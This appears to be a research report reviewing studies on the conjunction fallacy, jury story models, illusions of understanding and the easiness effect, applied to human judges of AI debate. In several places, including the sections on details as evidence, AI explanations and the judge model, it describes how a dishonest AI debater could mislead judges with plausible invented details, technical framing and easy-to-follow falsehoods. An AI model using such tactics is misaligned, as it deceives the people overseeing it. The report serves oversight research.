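Physicians made this error even when judging medical symptoms. Tversky and Kahneman asked them to rank symptoms by how likely a patient with a blood clot in the lung was to have them. Shortness of breath is typical in such patients, while partial paralysis is very unusual. Across five problems of this type, an average of 91% of the physicians ranked an unusual symptom together with a typical one as more likely than the unusual symptom alone.

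In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman gave a similar problem to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and that suspension. The average estimate (geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and more than three times as high, 0.47%, for both events.

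Each forecaster saw only one version, so none contradicted herself. Some in the first group may not have thought of an invasion of Poland, and people who learn of a new way an outcome could happen can reasonably think it more likely. But their estimate for the suspension by itself should then be at least as high as their estimate for the invasion and suspension together. As a group, the forecasters were either too confident about the detailed scenario or not confident enough about the general one.

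Adding a motive can also make an accusation more convincing. Students read about a businessman with a smuggling conviction who was under police investigation, and ranked the possible conclusions of the investigation by likelihood. When one conclusion was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it as more likely than that he was a drug addict. When the conclusion was that he had killed an employee "to prevent him from talking to the police", 50% did. The version with the motive is less probable, because he could have killed the employee for other reasons, such as revenge.

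### Why the detail persuades

Tversky and Kahneman attribute the error to people judging probability by similarity, or "representativeness". Linda sounds more like a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. When other students ranked the statements by how closely Linda resembled a typical member of each group, their average ranking was almost identical to the average ranking by probability (a correlation of 0.98). Critics such as Gerd Gigerenzer object that this notion of similarity is too vague to predict when people will make the error.

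A more precise proposal is that people average the probabilities of the parts. Someone who gives Linda a 90% chance of being a feminist and a 10% chance of being a bank teller would then give her a 50% chance of being both. But averaging can't explain why people sometimes judge a combination more likely than either part, since an average is never higher than both numbers. Tversky and Kahneman told 96 students about a runner whose best time for the mile was 4:06. Almost half (48%) thought it more likely that he would run the second half-mile in under 1:55 and finish in under four minutes than that he would do either one.

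Tentori and Crupi (2009), in *Explaining the Conjunction Fallacy*, propose that what matters is how strongly the evidence supports the added detail, not how probable the detail is. Evidence supports a claim if it makes the claim more probable than it was before. One common measure of support is:

support = log [P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false)]

A claim can be very probable and have no support from the evidence. In an experiment by Katya Tentori, Vincenzo Crupi and colleagues, participants learned that a person called O. has a degree in violin performance. They then chose the most probable of three statements:

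- O. is an expert mountaineer.
- O. is an expert mountaineer and gives music lessons.
- O. is an expert mountaineer and owns an umbrella.

Most participants considered owning an umbrella more probable than giving music lessons, because nearly everybody owns one. If people averaged probabilities, the umbrella should have produced more errors. But 83% of the people who committed the fallacy chose the music lessons, which a violin degree makes more likely, whereas the degree is irrelevant to owning an umbrella. The review *What Can the Conjunction Fallacy Tell Us About Human Reasoning?* reports a similar result for someone who is Swiss, where 79% of the errors involved being able to ski and 21% involved having a driving licence.

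This account makes the idea of similarity more exact, but it may be incomplete. A violin degree also makes music lessons relevant to mention, whereas it gives no reason to mention the umbrella. In *The conjunction fallacy*, Chung, Dorst and Mandelkern (2023) made a detail more relevant to the conversation without changing its probability or its support, and more people committed the fallacy. On either explanation, a debater could make a weak story more convincing by adding details that fit the known facts. Details that are merely likely to be true would help much less.

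### Whether the answers are really mistakes

Some researchers think that when "bank teller" appears next to "bank teller and feminist", participants naturally read the first as "bank teller but not feminist". On that reading, judging the second more likely breaks no rule of probability. But 60 of 62 physicians who were asked about this said they had taken each symptom to be one of several the patient might have. The forum post *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that the forecasters couldn't have made this mistake, because none of them saw both versions. Other researchers added "bank teller and not a feminist" as a third option, so participants had no reason to read "not a feminist" into "bank teller". Errors became less common but were still widespread.

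The word "probable" is also ambiguous. In *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999) argue that people take it to mean something like "plausible" because they expect the description of Linda to be relevant, and it would be irrelevant if the question were purely mathematical. Hertwig and Gigerenzer gave the Linda problem to 18 students in Munich, and 15 committed the fallacy. They then asked the students to explain "probability" to someone who didn't know the word, and only 7 of the 39 paraphrases were mathematical.

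People make the error much less often when asked how many people fit each description. Hertwig and Gigerenzer described 200 women like Linda and asked how many were bank tellers, how many were feminists and how many were both. None of 20 students broke the rule, and in a second experiment only 3 of 23 did. When the question still mentioned the 200 women but used the word "probability" again, 67% broke it. Tversky and Kahneman had already found that errors on a question about heart attacks and age fell from 65% with percentages to 25% with numbers of people. They think counting helps people see that one group is part of the other, while Hertwig and Gigerenzer think it mainly clarifies the question.

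Asking people to bet avoids the word "probable", since anyone who wants to win should choose the likelier event. Even so, 56% of Tversky and Kahneman's students bet on the feminist bank teller. Later studies used real money, and some reminded participants that both events had to happen for them to win. Errors became less common, but most people still made them. Hertwig and Gigerenzer reply that the drop from 89% to 56% in the Linda problem is what they would expect if the word "probable" had misled many people. That is a reasonable explanation for the drop, but it doesn't explain why 56% still made the error.

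Hertwig, Benz and Krauss (2008) argue in *The conjunction fallacy and the many meanings of and* that the word "and" can mislead people too. Someone who invites "friends and colleagues" to a party isn't inviting only the people who are both. Hertwig and Kahneman tested this together in an "adversarial collaboration", with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. In *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) report that asking for frequencies didn't remove the effect by itself. In the experiment without unrelated filler questions, clearer wording seemed to remove it, as Hertwig had predicted. People estimated that 21 of 100 women like Linda were bank tellers, 30 were "bank tellers and feminists" and 22 were "bank tellers and are feminists".

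That result didn't hold up in a much larger sample. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021) registered their methods in advance and tested 1,032 people online for *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*. Each participant answered one of the four questions about Linda and one of four about James, a rebellious college dropout from a family of artists. The table gives the average estimates, each a number of people out of 100.

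| Question | Linda | James |
|---|---|---|
| Likely trait alone (feminists; artists) | 58 | 36 |
| Unlikely trait alone (bank tellers; Republicans) | 10 | 18 |
| Both traits, joined by "and" | 19 | 15 |
| Both traits, joined by "and are" | 20 | 16 |

For Linda, adding the detail nearly doubled the estimate (d = 0.5), and the clearer wording made no difference. For James, there was no effect. The participants thought only 36 of 100 men like James were artists, so the added detail may not have fitted him well enough.

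Hertwig and Gigerenzer's students hardly ever made this error when they counted, probably because each estimated all three numbers and could compare them, whereas Chandrashekar and colleagues' participants had nothing to compare. Counting seems to help people notice when they contradict themselves, but it doesn't stop a fitting detail from raising the estimate of someone who hears only the detailed version. A judge usually hears only that version of a persuasive story, unless the opponent retells it without the detail.

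Wanting detail can be reasonable, because people value informative answers as well as safe ones. A forecast that inflation will be between 6% and 9% is more useful than one of 3% to 12%, though less likely to be right. Tversky and Kahneman accept that people may prefer the fuller description of Linda in conversation for this reason, but they doubt that it explains the bets or the numerical estimates. A judge in a debate has to decide what is true, and so has to separate how informative a claim is from how likely it is.

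### From single statements to whole cases

Tversky and Kahneman observe that an attorney who adds guesses about motive or method can make a case more coherent, although the guesses can only make it less probable. In *Truth, Probability, and Evidence in Judicial Reasoning*, Cevolani and Crupi (2022) relate the conjunction fallacy to how judges and other legal experts weigh evidence.

The main theory of how jurors put evidence together is Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie's story model. Jurors hear evidence out of order, from several witnesses, with pieces missing. According to Pennington and Hastie's *Explanation-Based Decision Making* (1987), jurors turn this evidence into a story in which events lead to goals, goals to actions and actions to consequences, and they fill the gaps with their own inferences. They then learn the possible verdicts from the judge's instructions and choose the one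 that best matches their story, so the evidence affects the verdict through the story.

In this model, jurors accept a story if it is coherent, meaning it has all its parts, doesn't contradict itself and resembles how things usually happen. They are more confident in it if it covers more of the evidence and no other story is equally coherent. This may explain why adding a motive made the smuggler's crime seem more likely, since a story about a killing is incomplete without a goal.

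OnFiction's *Juries and Stories* (2011) summarises an experiment in which Pennington and Hastie used a real trial over a killing outside a bar. Participants read the evidence, gave a verdict and then took a surprise memory test. Those who had voted guilty remembered more statements from the prosecution's story. They also mistakenly remembered more statements that fitted that story but had never been in the evidence. Those who had voted not guilty did the same with the defence's story. This experiment couldn't show that stories cause verdicts, because people might reach a verdict first and make up a story afterwards to justify it.

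To find out, Pennington and Hastie varied how easily people could build each story. They had 130 students listen to a recording of 100 sentences of trial evidence, 50 for each side, with the prosecution always first. Each side's sentences came either in story order, which followed the events as they happened, or in witness order, which followed the original testimony. The students then chose between murder and not guilty by reason of self-defence. The table gives the share who voted guilty.

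| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

All four groups got the same evidence, yet the conviction rate was 47 percentage points higher when only the prosecution used story order than when only the defence did. Each group had about 32 students, so any one of these rates could be off by about 15 points, but chance is very unlikely to explain a 47-point gap. When both sides used the same order, the advantages roughly cancelled out.

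Students who heard both sides in story order were more confident in their verdicts than the others. Pennington and Hastie hadn't predicted this, and it is hard to reconcile with their claim that a second coherent story makes people less certain. The result would make sense if people took the ease of following the evidence as a sign that they had understood the case.

This experiment varied the order of the evidence, not the amount of detail, so it shows the influence of coherence rather than of invention. It also used students who decided alone. In *Jury decision making and the Story Model*, Reardon later tested participants who deliberated and found that the effect of evidence order on their stories depended on how they deliberated and whether they came from the local community. In *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior*, Hastie and Pennington acknowledge that they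 studied ordinary criminal cases and not ones that provoke strong emotion or prejudice. They also conclude that jurors give too little weight to the credibility of witnesses and the strength of each step from evidence to conclusion, and a coherent story can hide weaknesses in either.

### A long falsehood can be easy to follow

A long false story can convince people if each detail prepares the listener for the next, because it can then be easier to follow than a short list of unconnected facts. The listener may take that ease as a sign of truth, even though each added detail makes the whole story less probable. An honest account may have gaps where nobody knows what happened, but a liar can fill the same gaps with whatever fits.

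An account with fewer details isn't necessarily more likely than a rival account, because the conjunction rule applies only to a story and a shorter version of the same story. A true explanation can also combine many claims. A judge who is 90% sure of each step in a five-step explanation should be only 59% sure that all the steps are right, if her doubts about them are independent. Counting details would therefore penalize an honest debater who has to explain a great deal. It makes more sense to ask whether the conclusion needs each detail. Whether he killed the employee doesn't depend on his motive, so a judge can set the motive aside and consider whether the evidence shows that he did it.

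### When detail is evidence

Details can make a story more probable once somebody has checked them. Suppose a judge gives a witness a 50% chance of having been at the scene. The witness mentions five details that the judge can check independently. Someone who was there would get each one right 90% of the time, and someone who was guessing would get each one right half the time. A real witness would then get all five right with a probability of 0.59, and a guesser with a probability of only 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. If all five turn out to be correct, the probability that the witness was there is:

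0.59 / (0.59 + 0.03) ≈ 95%

With five unchecked details, the story had a 59% chance of being entirely true. Confirming those same details raises the witness's credibility from 50% to 95%. This is consistent with the conjunction rule because the check gives the judge new evidence. She had only the witness's word for the details, but now she knows that all five are correct, which would rarely happen if the witness were guessing.

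Unchecked details can also be weak evidence that a story is true if they are hard or risky to invent. Someone who wasn't there may hesitate to describe the room because a witness could contradict her. This reasoning fails when a speaker can easily invent details that fit the story and knows which ones nobody can check. Training an AI debater to win would tend to reward both abilities.

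## How people overrate their own understanding

People who follow a clear explanation may believe its conclusion and also feel that they now understand the subject. If they understand less than they think, they may stop asking questions too soon and be too sure of their judgment. Psychologists have studied a mistake of this kind, the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand how something works in more detail than they do.

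### Explaining a zipper

In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood devices such as zippers and can openers, and then had them try to explain a few. Gaviria and Corredor (2024), in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, and Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, describe the procedure:

1. Participants learned to rate their understanding from 1 (shallow) to 7 (expert), using examples of what people at different levels could explain.
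2. They rated how well they understood 48 items.
3. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of how four of the items work, and rated their understanding of them again.
4. They answered a diagnostic question that only someone who knows the mechanism could answer, and gave another rating. In Silk-Eglit and Kurtz's version, one such question was how pulling the handle of an air pump makes air enter the chamber.
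5. They read an expert's explanation, rated how much they had understood before reading it, and rated how much they understood now.

People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain the items. Gaviria and Corredor cite an estimate of d = 0.49 from two of Rozenblit and Keil's studies. At that size, the average first rating is higher than about 69% of the later ones.

Rozenblit and Keil also tested other kinds of knowledge. Ratings fell much less for facts, such as the capitals of countries, and for stories, such as film plots. They didn't fall for procedures, such as how to cook pasta. If people overrated everything they know, or gave lower numbers whenever someone asked them twice, ratings should have fallen for procedures too.

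Later experiments suggest that the illusion is less specific. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) ran three preregistered experiments with 831 people, who explained one thing and then re-rated their understanding of all six things on a list. After trying to explain a zipper, for example, people also thought they knew less about how snow forms. In two of the experiments, a control group copied out a description of a room instead. Their ratings also fell slightly (d = 0.10), and in the first of these two experiments the fall was half as large as among people who had explained something. Part of the usual drop in ratings therefore comes from rating the same thing twice.

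In *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, Wilson notes that Meyers and colleagues' participants re-rated everything on one page, which may have led them to compare the items. But Wilson used a different procedure and also found that people lowered their ratings of how well they understood devices they hadn't explained. Their ratings fell even more for these devices than for the ones they had explained. Part of the drop lasted a week. Trying to explain something seems to make people more modest in general, which is less useful to a judge than learning which of two cases she has failed to understand.

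### Why people think they know more

People may confuse knowing what a device does with knowing how its parts do it. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* notes that everyday language doesn't distinguish the two. Someone who asks "How does this work?" while connecting a phone to a speaker wants instructions, not an explanation of short-range radio waves. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz tested this with 83 students. Some rated their general understanding of each device, and others rated how deeply they understood its physical workings. Asking about physical workings reduced the illusion of understanding (d = 0.60). The illusion disappeared for the air pump and shrank for the zipper.

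On this evidence, some people who seem to overrate their understanding have only misread the question. But misreading can't explain all of the overrating, because Meyers and colleagues told participants in their second experiment to consider whether they could explain the causal chain, and ratings still fell.

People may also mistake access to knowledge for knowledge. Wilson describes a study in which Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb told participants about invented phenomena. Participants thought they understood a phenomenon better if they read that scientists understood it and that the explanation was easily available. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* extends this to search engines and AI systems, whose answers are so easy to get that people may count them as things they already know. A debate judge might make the same mistake, because she has two knowledgeable systems in front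 of her.

Rozenblit and Keil also suggested that the illusion arises partly because people rarely have to explain how things work. Someone who doesn't know how to cook pasta finds out when she tries, but she can use zippers all her life without discovering that she can't explain them. This fits the finding that the illusion doesn't occur for procedures.

Regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme ratings to be followed by more average ones, could explain a drop in the average rating by itself only if researchers selected the items that people rated highly. Otherwise, it should raise low ratings as well as lower high ones.

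Reflective people seem somewhat less prone to the illusion. Gaviria and Corredor cite an earlier finding that people with higher CRT scores overrated their understanding of commercial products less. In their own experiment, 255 students rated how well they understood events in their country's history, some of them under time pressure and with a memory task. If careful thought limits the illusion, the time pressure and memory task should have made it larger, but they had no direct effect. In exploratory analyses, the illusion was larger among students who did worse on the memory task and smaller among more analytical students. These correlations could reflect general ability.

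### Explaining a policy

People who discover that they understand a subject poorly might hold their opinions about it less firmly. Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues tested this in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (2013), using policies such as a flat tax and a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions. In the first experiment, 198 Americans rated their understanding of six policies and then explained how two of them would work. Their average rating then fell from 3.82 to 3.45 on a seven-point scale.

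Fernbach and colleagues measured how extreme an opinion was by its distance from the middle of another seven-point scale:

extremity = |rating − 4|

Extremity was scored from 0 for a neutral opinion to 3 for the strongest support or opposition. Among the 87 people who gave their opinions both before and after explaining, the average fell from 1.41 to 1.28. These people might have felt obliged to soften their views after a poor explanation, so Fernbach and colleagues asked the other participants for their opinions only after explaining. Those opinions were also more moderate, averaging 1.19.

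In a second experiment with 112 people, some explained how a policy works and others listed their reasons for supporting or opposing it. As in the first experiment, explaining moderated people's opinions. Listing reasons only slightly lowered people's ratings of their own understanding, mostly among those who couldn't think of any. Fernbach and colleagues suggest that people can give a reason by citing a value or a feeling, without noticing that they don't know how the policy would work.

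Later studies have not replicated the change in opinions. Crawford and Ruscio (2021), in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, repeated the second experiment twice, with 306 and 405 people, and a third experiment once, with 343. People again reported understanding the policies less after explaining them, but their opinions were no more moderate. Crawford and Ruscio did confirm an older finding that justifying a belief strengthens it. Walker, Zhang and Cheng (2024), in *Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism*, studied 5,139 people in Hong Kong and found that those who had set out their understanding of a policy held more extreme positions.

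Political opinions may be especially hard to change because they depend on both values and beliefs about how policies work. Someone deciding a factual question has less reason to defend a side. Still, the replications show that people can lose confidence in their understanding without changing their conclusions.

Admitting ignorance may do more to change whom people listen to. In earlier work that Meyers and colleagues describe, people first tried to explain an economic issue, such as how trade with China affects the American economy. Afterwards, they moved further towards a consensus view when it came from professional economists than when it came from members of the public. People who hadn't been asked to explain anything showed no such preference. This preference would help a judge who could consult an independent expert, but it wouldn't help her choose between two debaters who both know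 more than she does.

### When science is easy to read

Clear writing can produce a similar overconfidence. *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims* describes experiments in which Lisa Scharrer and colleagues had people without medical training read arguments for medical claims. One version used many technical terms, and the other replaced them with familiar words. Both dealt with the same complex question, which only an expert could judge reliably. Readers of the easy version agreed more with the claims, were more confident in their own judgment and felt less need to consult an expert. Psychologists call this the easiness effect.

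Salzmann, Walther and Kaspar (2025), in *A new dimension of simplified science communication*, tested the effect with animated videos. They made two videos of about two minutes each for each of four real psychological studies, one based on the scientific abstract and one on a plain-language summary. The 179 participants were university students from other fields, and each saw only one kind of video. The table gives their average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7. The last three effect sizes were calculated from the reported averages and standard deviations.

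| Statement | Plain language | Scientific abstract | Difference (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The summary is comprehensible | 5.68 | 5.13 | 0.67 |
| The summary is trustworthy | 5.16 | 4.56 | 0.58 |
| I can evaluate whether the study is right | 3.52 | 3.11 | 0.31 |
| I can decide without further information | 3.14 | 2.92 | 0.16 (not reliable) |

Plain language had a larger effect on students' trust in the summary than on their trust in themselves. Even with plain language, students on average rated their ability to evaluate the study below the middle of the scale. They had no way to check the studies, so the experiment can't show that their extra trust was misplaced. Scharrer and colleagues' work is more worrying in this respect, because some of it used claims that were false but plausible.

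Salzmann and colleagues offer two explanations. Readers may conclude from a simple text that the subject itself is simple, and so overestimate their ability to judge it. Or ease of processing may make the information seem familiar and true, as in the experiments on trivia. Telling people how complex the subject is should correct the first mistake, but Salzmann and colleagues report that this only partly reduced the effect in an earlier experiment. They tested a four-and-a-half-minute video explaining the easiness effect and how to resist it, but it made no detectable difference. Scharrer and colleagues had more success with labels stating that fact-checkers disputed the content. Readers became more sceptical and more inclined to consult an expert, but they still found the easy texts more persuasive than the difficult ones.

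In one experiment that Salzmann and colleagues review, the easiness effect appeared only when a text agreed with what readers already believed. Plain wording may therefore help the intuitive answer more than the surprising one, which puts someone defending a complex truth at a disadvantage. Other studies found that references and details about methods made texts more credible, contrary to the easiness effect. A debater could use both by stating the conclusion plainly and citing research to support it.

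### Explanations from AI systems

Language models produce fluent explanations for wrong answers as readily as for right ones. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers and colleagues varied the length and wording of explanations by models including OpenAI's GPT-3.5. People were more confident in an answer when its explanation was longer, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They were less confident when an explanation included "I am not sure" than when it included "I am somewhat sure". Such expressions of doubt help only if the model uses them when it should, and training a model to win debates gives it little incentive to do so.

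An answer can raise confidence even without an explanation. In the experiment reported in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), people answered questions and then had another chance after seeing a language model's answers. Among those who also saw how confident the model was, accuracy rose from 62% to 70%, while average confidence rose from 69% to 85%. Overconfidence is the difference between the two:

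before: 68.5 − 62.4 = 6.1 points

after: 84.5 − 69.9 = 14.6 points

The model's help made people more accurate and more than doubled their overconfidence.

In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), people saw visualisations meant to show how an AI system reached its decisions. Adding an explanation written by a language model raised both their ratings of how well they understood the system and their trust in it. These ratings don't show that anyone understood more. According to *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), Chromik and colleagues found that people who had received explanations of an AI system felt they understood it, but did poorly at predicting its decisions in new cases.

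Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, put people in a situation closer to that of a debate judge. They gave high-school graduates difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. Each person saw eight answers from an AI system, four right and four wrong, and earned $0.25 for each one they judged correctly. The participants were split into five groups of 25. The first saw only the answers. The second also saw the model's reasoning trace, which is the text it generates before it answers, and the third saw a summary of that trace. The fourth read arguments for the answer, and the fifth read arguments for and against it. The share of wrong answers that people accepted can be calculated from the other figures in the paper.

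| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgments correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Full reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Arguments for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

One-sided arguments made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. People who read arguments on both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers, and Palod and colleagues conclude that only this format truly helped people tell right from wrong. That conclusion is stronger than the figures support, because full reasoning traces led to the same overall accuracy. The two formats also had similar values of d′, which measures the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones separately from caution: about 0.58 with traces and 0.54 with arguments on both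 sides. People who read both sides were mainly more cautious, which wouldn't help a judge who has to pick one of two answers. Each acceptance rate is also based on only about 100 judgments, so it could be off by about 10 points.

Still, both groups did better than people who saw only the answers, whose d′ was about 0.19. Palod and colleagues also report that arguments on both sides helped most when people doubted they could solve the problem themselves, as a debate judge usually would. But a single model wrote the arguments for and against a single answer, without trying to make either side win or having them respond to each other.

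### Asking a judge to explain both cases

If a judge feels sure mainly because both debaters were clear, her confidence is a poor guide to whether her verdict is right. Accepting confident verdicts and rechecking only the hesitant ones would then be risky. Having the judge explain each debater's case in her own words before she decides might help, but no one seems to have tested this in a debate, and the related evidence supports only part of the idea.

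Explaining would probably make the judge less sure that she understands, since that result has been replicated. It might also help her learn, because, as Meyers and colleagues note, people often learn more by explaining material than by reading it twice. There is less reason to expect a better verdict, since people who explained policies mostly kept their opinions, and asking for written reasons had only a small effect on reasoning problems. Asking her instead why she favours one side may make her more attached to it.

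Asking a judge to explain both cases could even favour the simple falsehood. Suppose she tries to repeat each argument from the debate about the disease test. She easily repeats the short case for 99%, but partway through the case for 9% she forgets where the 999 false positives came from. If she takes her difficulty as a sign that the argument is weak, the exercise has hurt the honest debater, who argued for 9%.

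Rozenblit and Keil's diagnostic question may be a better model. Someone could ask the judge how many of the 1,098 people with a positive result are ill. If she can't answer, she learns what she is missing, and the honest debater can explain that step again. If she answers 99, she has the main number she needs to reject the 99% answer. But someone has to choose the question, and a dishonest debater would prefer one about how reliably the test detects the disease. An experiment could randomly assign judges to explain both debaters' cases, answer questions chosen by each debater, or copy out part of the transcript, then compare the accuracy of their verdicts and their confidence.

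## What the psychology predicts for a judge choosing between two debaters

Several of these influences may affect a judge in the same debate, and they can conflict. For example, a short false answer is easy to follow but may sound too thin for a hard question. Predicting the verdict requires knowing which answer each influence helps and how strong that influence is compared with the evidence.

### Which answer each influence helps

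| What influences the judge | Answer it helps |
|---|---|
| Ease of processing | The one that is easier to follow, usually the simple falsehood |
| A tempting first answer | The simple falsehood |
| A preference for few causes | The one with fewer causes, often the simple falsehood |
| Repetition | The one the judge hears more often |
| Details that fit the known facts | The more detailed one, true or false |
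| Wanting an explanation as complex as the event | The more elaborate one, if the question seems complex |
| Technical wording and irrelevant science | The one that sounds more scientific, true or false |
| An argument the judge can check | The truth |

The influences that make elaborate answers more convincing could help a debater defend a complex truth, but a dishonest debater can elaborate too. She can state a simple conclusion and surround it with mechanisms and technical terms, while the honest debater can only use true details. The simple falsehood should be most persuasive when the question looks simple, as with the disease test, because the judge has no reason to expect a long answer. It should be less persuasive on a question such as why a country's population keeps growing, where a single cause may seem inadequate.

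### A model of the choice

Suppose the judge forms an impression of how strong each side is and picks the side that seems stronger. Each impression includes some noise, meaning random variation from things like a missed sentence or a lapse of attention.

impression of the truth = e + noise

impression of the falsehood = f + noise

Here e is the truth's evidence advantage, or how much stronger it seems because of the evidence and arguments. The falsehood's ease advantage, f, is how much stronger it seems because it is easier to process or more intuitive. Both are in standard deviations of the noise in judging one side. The truth wins if the difference between the two noises doesn't outweigh e − f. If the noises are independent and normally distributed, their variances add up to 2, so their difference has a standard deviation of √2. Therefore:

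P(judge is right) = Φ((e − f) / √2)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the share of a bell curve below a given point. Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is about 84%.

For illustration, let f be 0.37, the effect of repetition that Ye and colleagues estimated. If e = 1, the judge is right 76% of the time without the ease advantage and 67% with it:

Φ(1 / √2) ≈ 0.76

Φ((1 − 0.37) / √2) ≈ 0.67

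If e is only 0.3, accuracy falls from 58% to 48%, slightly worse than the 50% expected from guessing. The last column shows the result if the judge instead prefers the more elaborate answer and this preference favours the true answer by the same amount.

| Evidence advantage (e) | No ease advantage | Falsehood has the advantage (f = 0.37) | Truth has the advantage (f = −0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 98% | 97% | 99% |
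| 2 | 92% | 88% | 95% |
| 1 | 76% | 67% | 83% |
| 0.3 | 58% | 48% | 68% |
| 0 | 50% | 40% | 60% |

Ease of processing lowers the judge's accuracy by about 10 percentage points when the evidence is hard to see, as when complexity hides it, and by less than 2 points when the evidence is overwhelming.

Earlier results suggest which rows are realistic. The ability to tell true from false, d′, is also measured in standard deviations of noise. With the average d′ of 1.19 for news headlines, a reader choosing between a true headline and a false one would be right 80% of the time. Palod and colleagues' participants, who read arguments for and against each answer to a science problem, had a d′ of about 0.54, which corresponds to 65%. These figures already include any influence of ease, so they are closer to e − f than to e.

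Adding judges helps only if e is larger than f, because a majority vote averages out noise but not an ease advantage that affects every judge. With three independent judges, a majority vote raises 67% accuracy to 75% but lowers 48% accuracy to 47%.

### How complexity hides the evidence

A proof may be conclusive and still give the truth little advantage, because what counts is how much of it the judge can follow. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, model a person checking the claims of a single AI system. In their model, a person's reliability at each check depends on the cognitive load, meaning how much she must read and keep in mind:

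reliability = A × exp(−load / capacity)

A is at most 1 and grows with effort and expertise. Capacity also grows with expertise. The exponential term is 0.90 if the load is a tenth of the person's capacity and 0.61 if it is half. Zhang and colleagues offer this formula as an illustration and didn't fit it to human data.

They use it to ask when several small checks are better than one large one. In their example, a person verifying the product of two matrices (tables of numbers) can either redo the whole multiplication or spend the same total effort on five quick random tests.

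| Method | Highest chance of accepting a false claim | Lowest chance of accepting a true claim |
|---|---|---|
| Redo the multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Five quick tests | 3.3% | 91.1% |

The quick tests protect better against false claims, but a true claim has to pass all five. The comparison also depends on the assumed loads. When Zhang and colleagues halved the load of the full multiplication, it did about as well as the quick tests against false claims (3.4%) and better on true ones (96.6%).

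Debate is supposed to reduce the load in a similar way, by narrowing a long argument to one disputed step. Zhang and colleagues cite less encouraging results from Saunders and colleagues (2020), whose human judges each saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but they disagreed widely about individual steps, and their combined verdicts were unreliable.

### Arguments against a tempting answer

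Some experiments on reasoning problems come close to a very short debate. *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (Trouche, Sander and Mercier, 2014) used a problem in which Paul, who is married, is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick, who is unmarried. Participants had to say whether a married person is looking at an unmarried one. Most people answer that there is no way to tell, but the answer is yes whether or not Linda is married. If she is married, she is looking at Patrick, who is unmarried, and if she is unmarried, Paul, who is married, is looking at her.

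In one experiment, participants answered the problem, read an argument for each side and could then change their answer. Of the 55 people in the analysis, 5 were right at first. Another 21 switched to the correct answer after reading the arguments, and nobody switched away from it, so 26 (47%) ended up right. People who had been confident in the wrong answer were no less likely to switch. To check that people weren't persuaded by the wording of the correct argument alone, Trouche and colleagues changed the question so that the same argument became invalid. It misled only 1 of the 26 people who had answered the new question correctly.

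According to the formula, 9% accuracy corresponds to e − f = −1.9, and 47% to −0.1. These figures are rough because the problem offered three possible answers rather than two. They suggest that a tempting answer can have an advantage much larger than 0.37, at least on problems that researchers chose because they mislead people, and that one good argument can remove nearly all of it.

The results expose a weakness in the model, too. If everyone's impressions were noisy, some people should have switched from right to wrong. But in the four experiments where Trouche and colleagues could have seen this on the original problems, none of 79 correct answers gave way to the wrong argument. People who understand such a proof seem to stop being swayed. A better model for these problems might therefore separate the share of judges who understand the proof (u) from the rest:

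P(judge is right) = u + (1 − u) × Φ((e − f) / √2)

Suppose 40% of judges understand the proof, and the others get nothing from the evidence (e = 0) but are still swayed by ease as usual (f = 0.37). Then 64% of verdicts are right. This model resembles the knowledge-first account of the illusory truth effect, whereas in the original formula ease sways even people who know better.

In many debates, hardly any judge will be able to verify the whole proof. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes experiments in which language models were as persuasive when arguing for falsehoods as for truths if the listener initially had little confidence. This suggests that e can be close to zero.

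### How large the ease advantage might be

The figure of 0.37 could be too high for a debate. It describes repeated trivia, and researchers often calculate it from averages of many ratings, which are less noisy than a single verdict. Ye and colleagues' draft estimate for people who judged truth at first exposure is lower, at f = 0.10. With that value, accuracy would rise from 67% to 74% when e = 1, and from 48% to 56% when e = 0.3.

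Hiring professionals as judges may not remove the advantage of claims that are easy to process. *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect* reports that repetition makes headlines seem truer even to people who review online content for a living, though thinking about accuracy when they first see a headline protects them.

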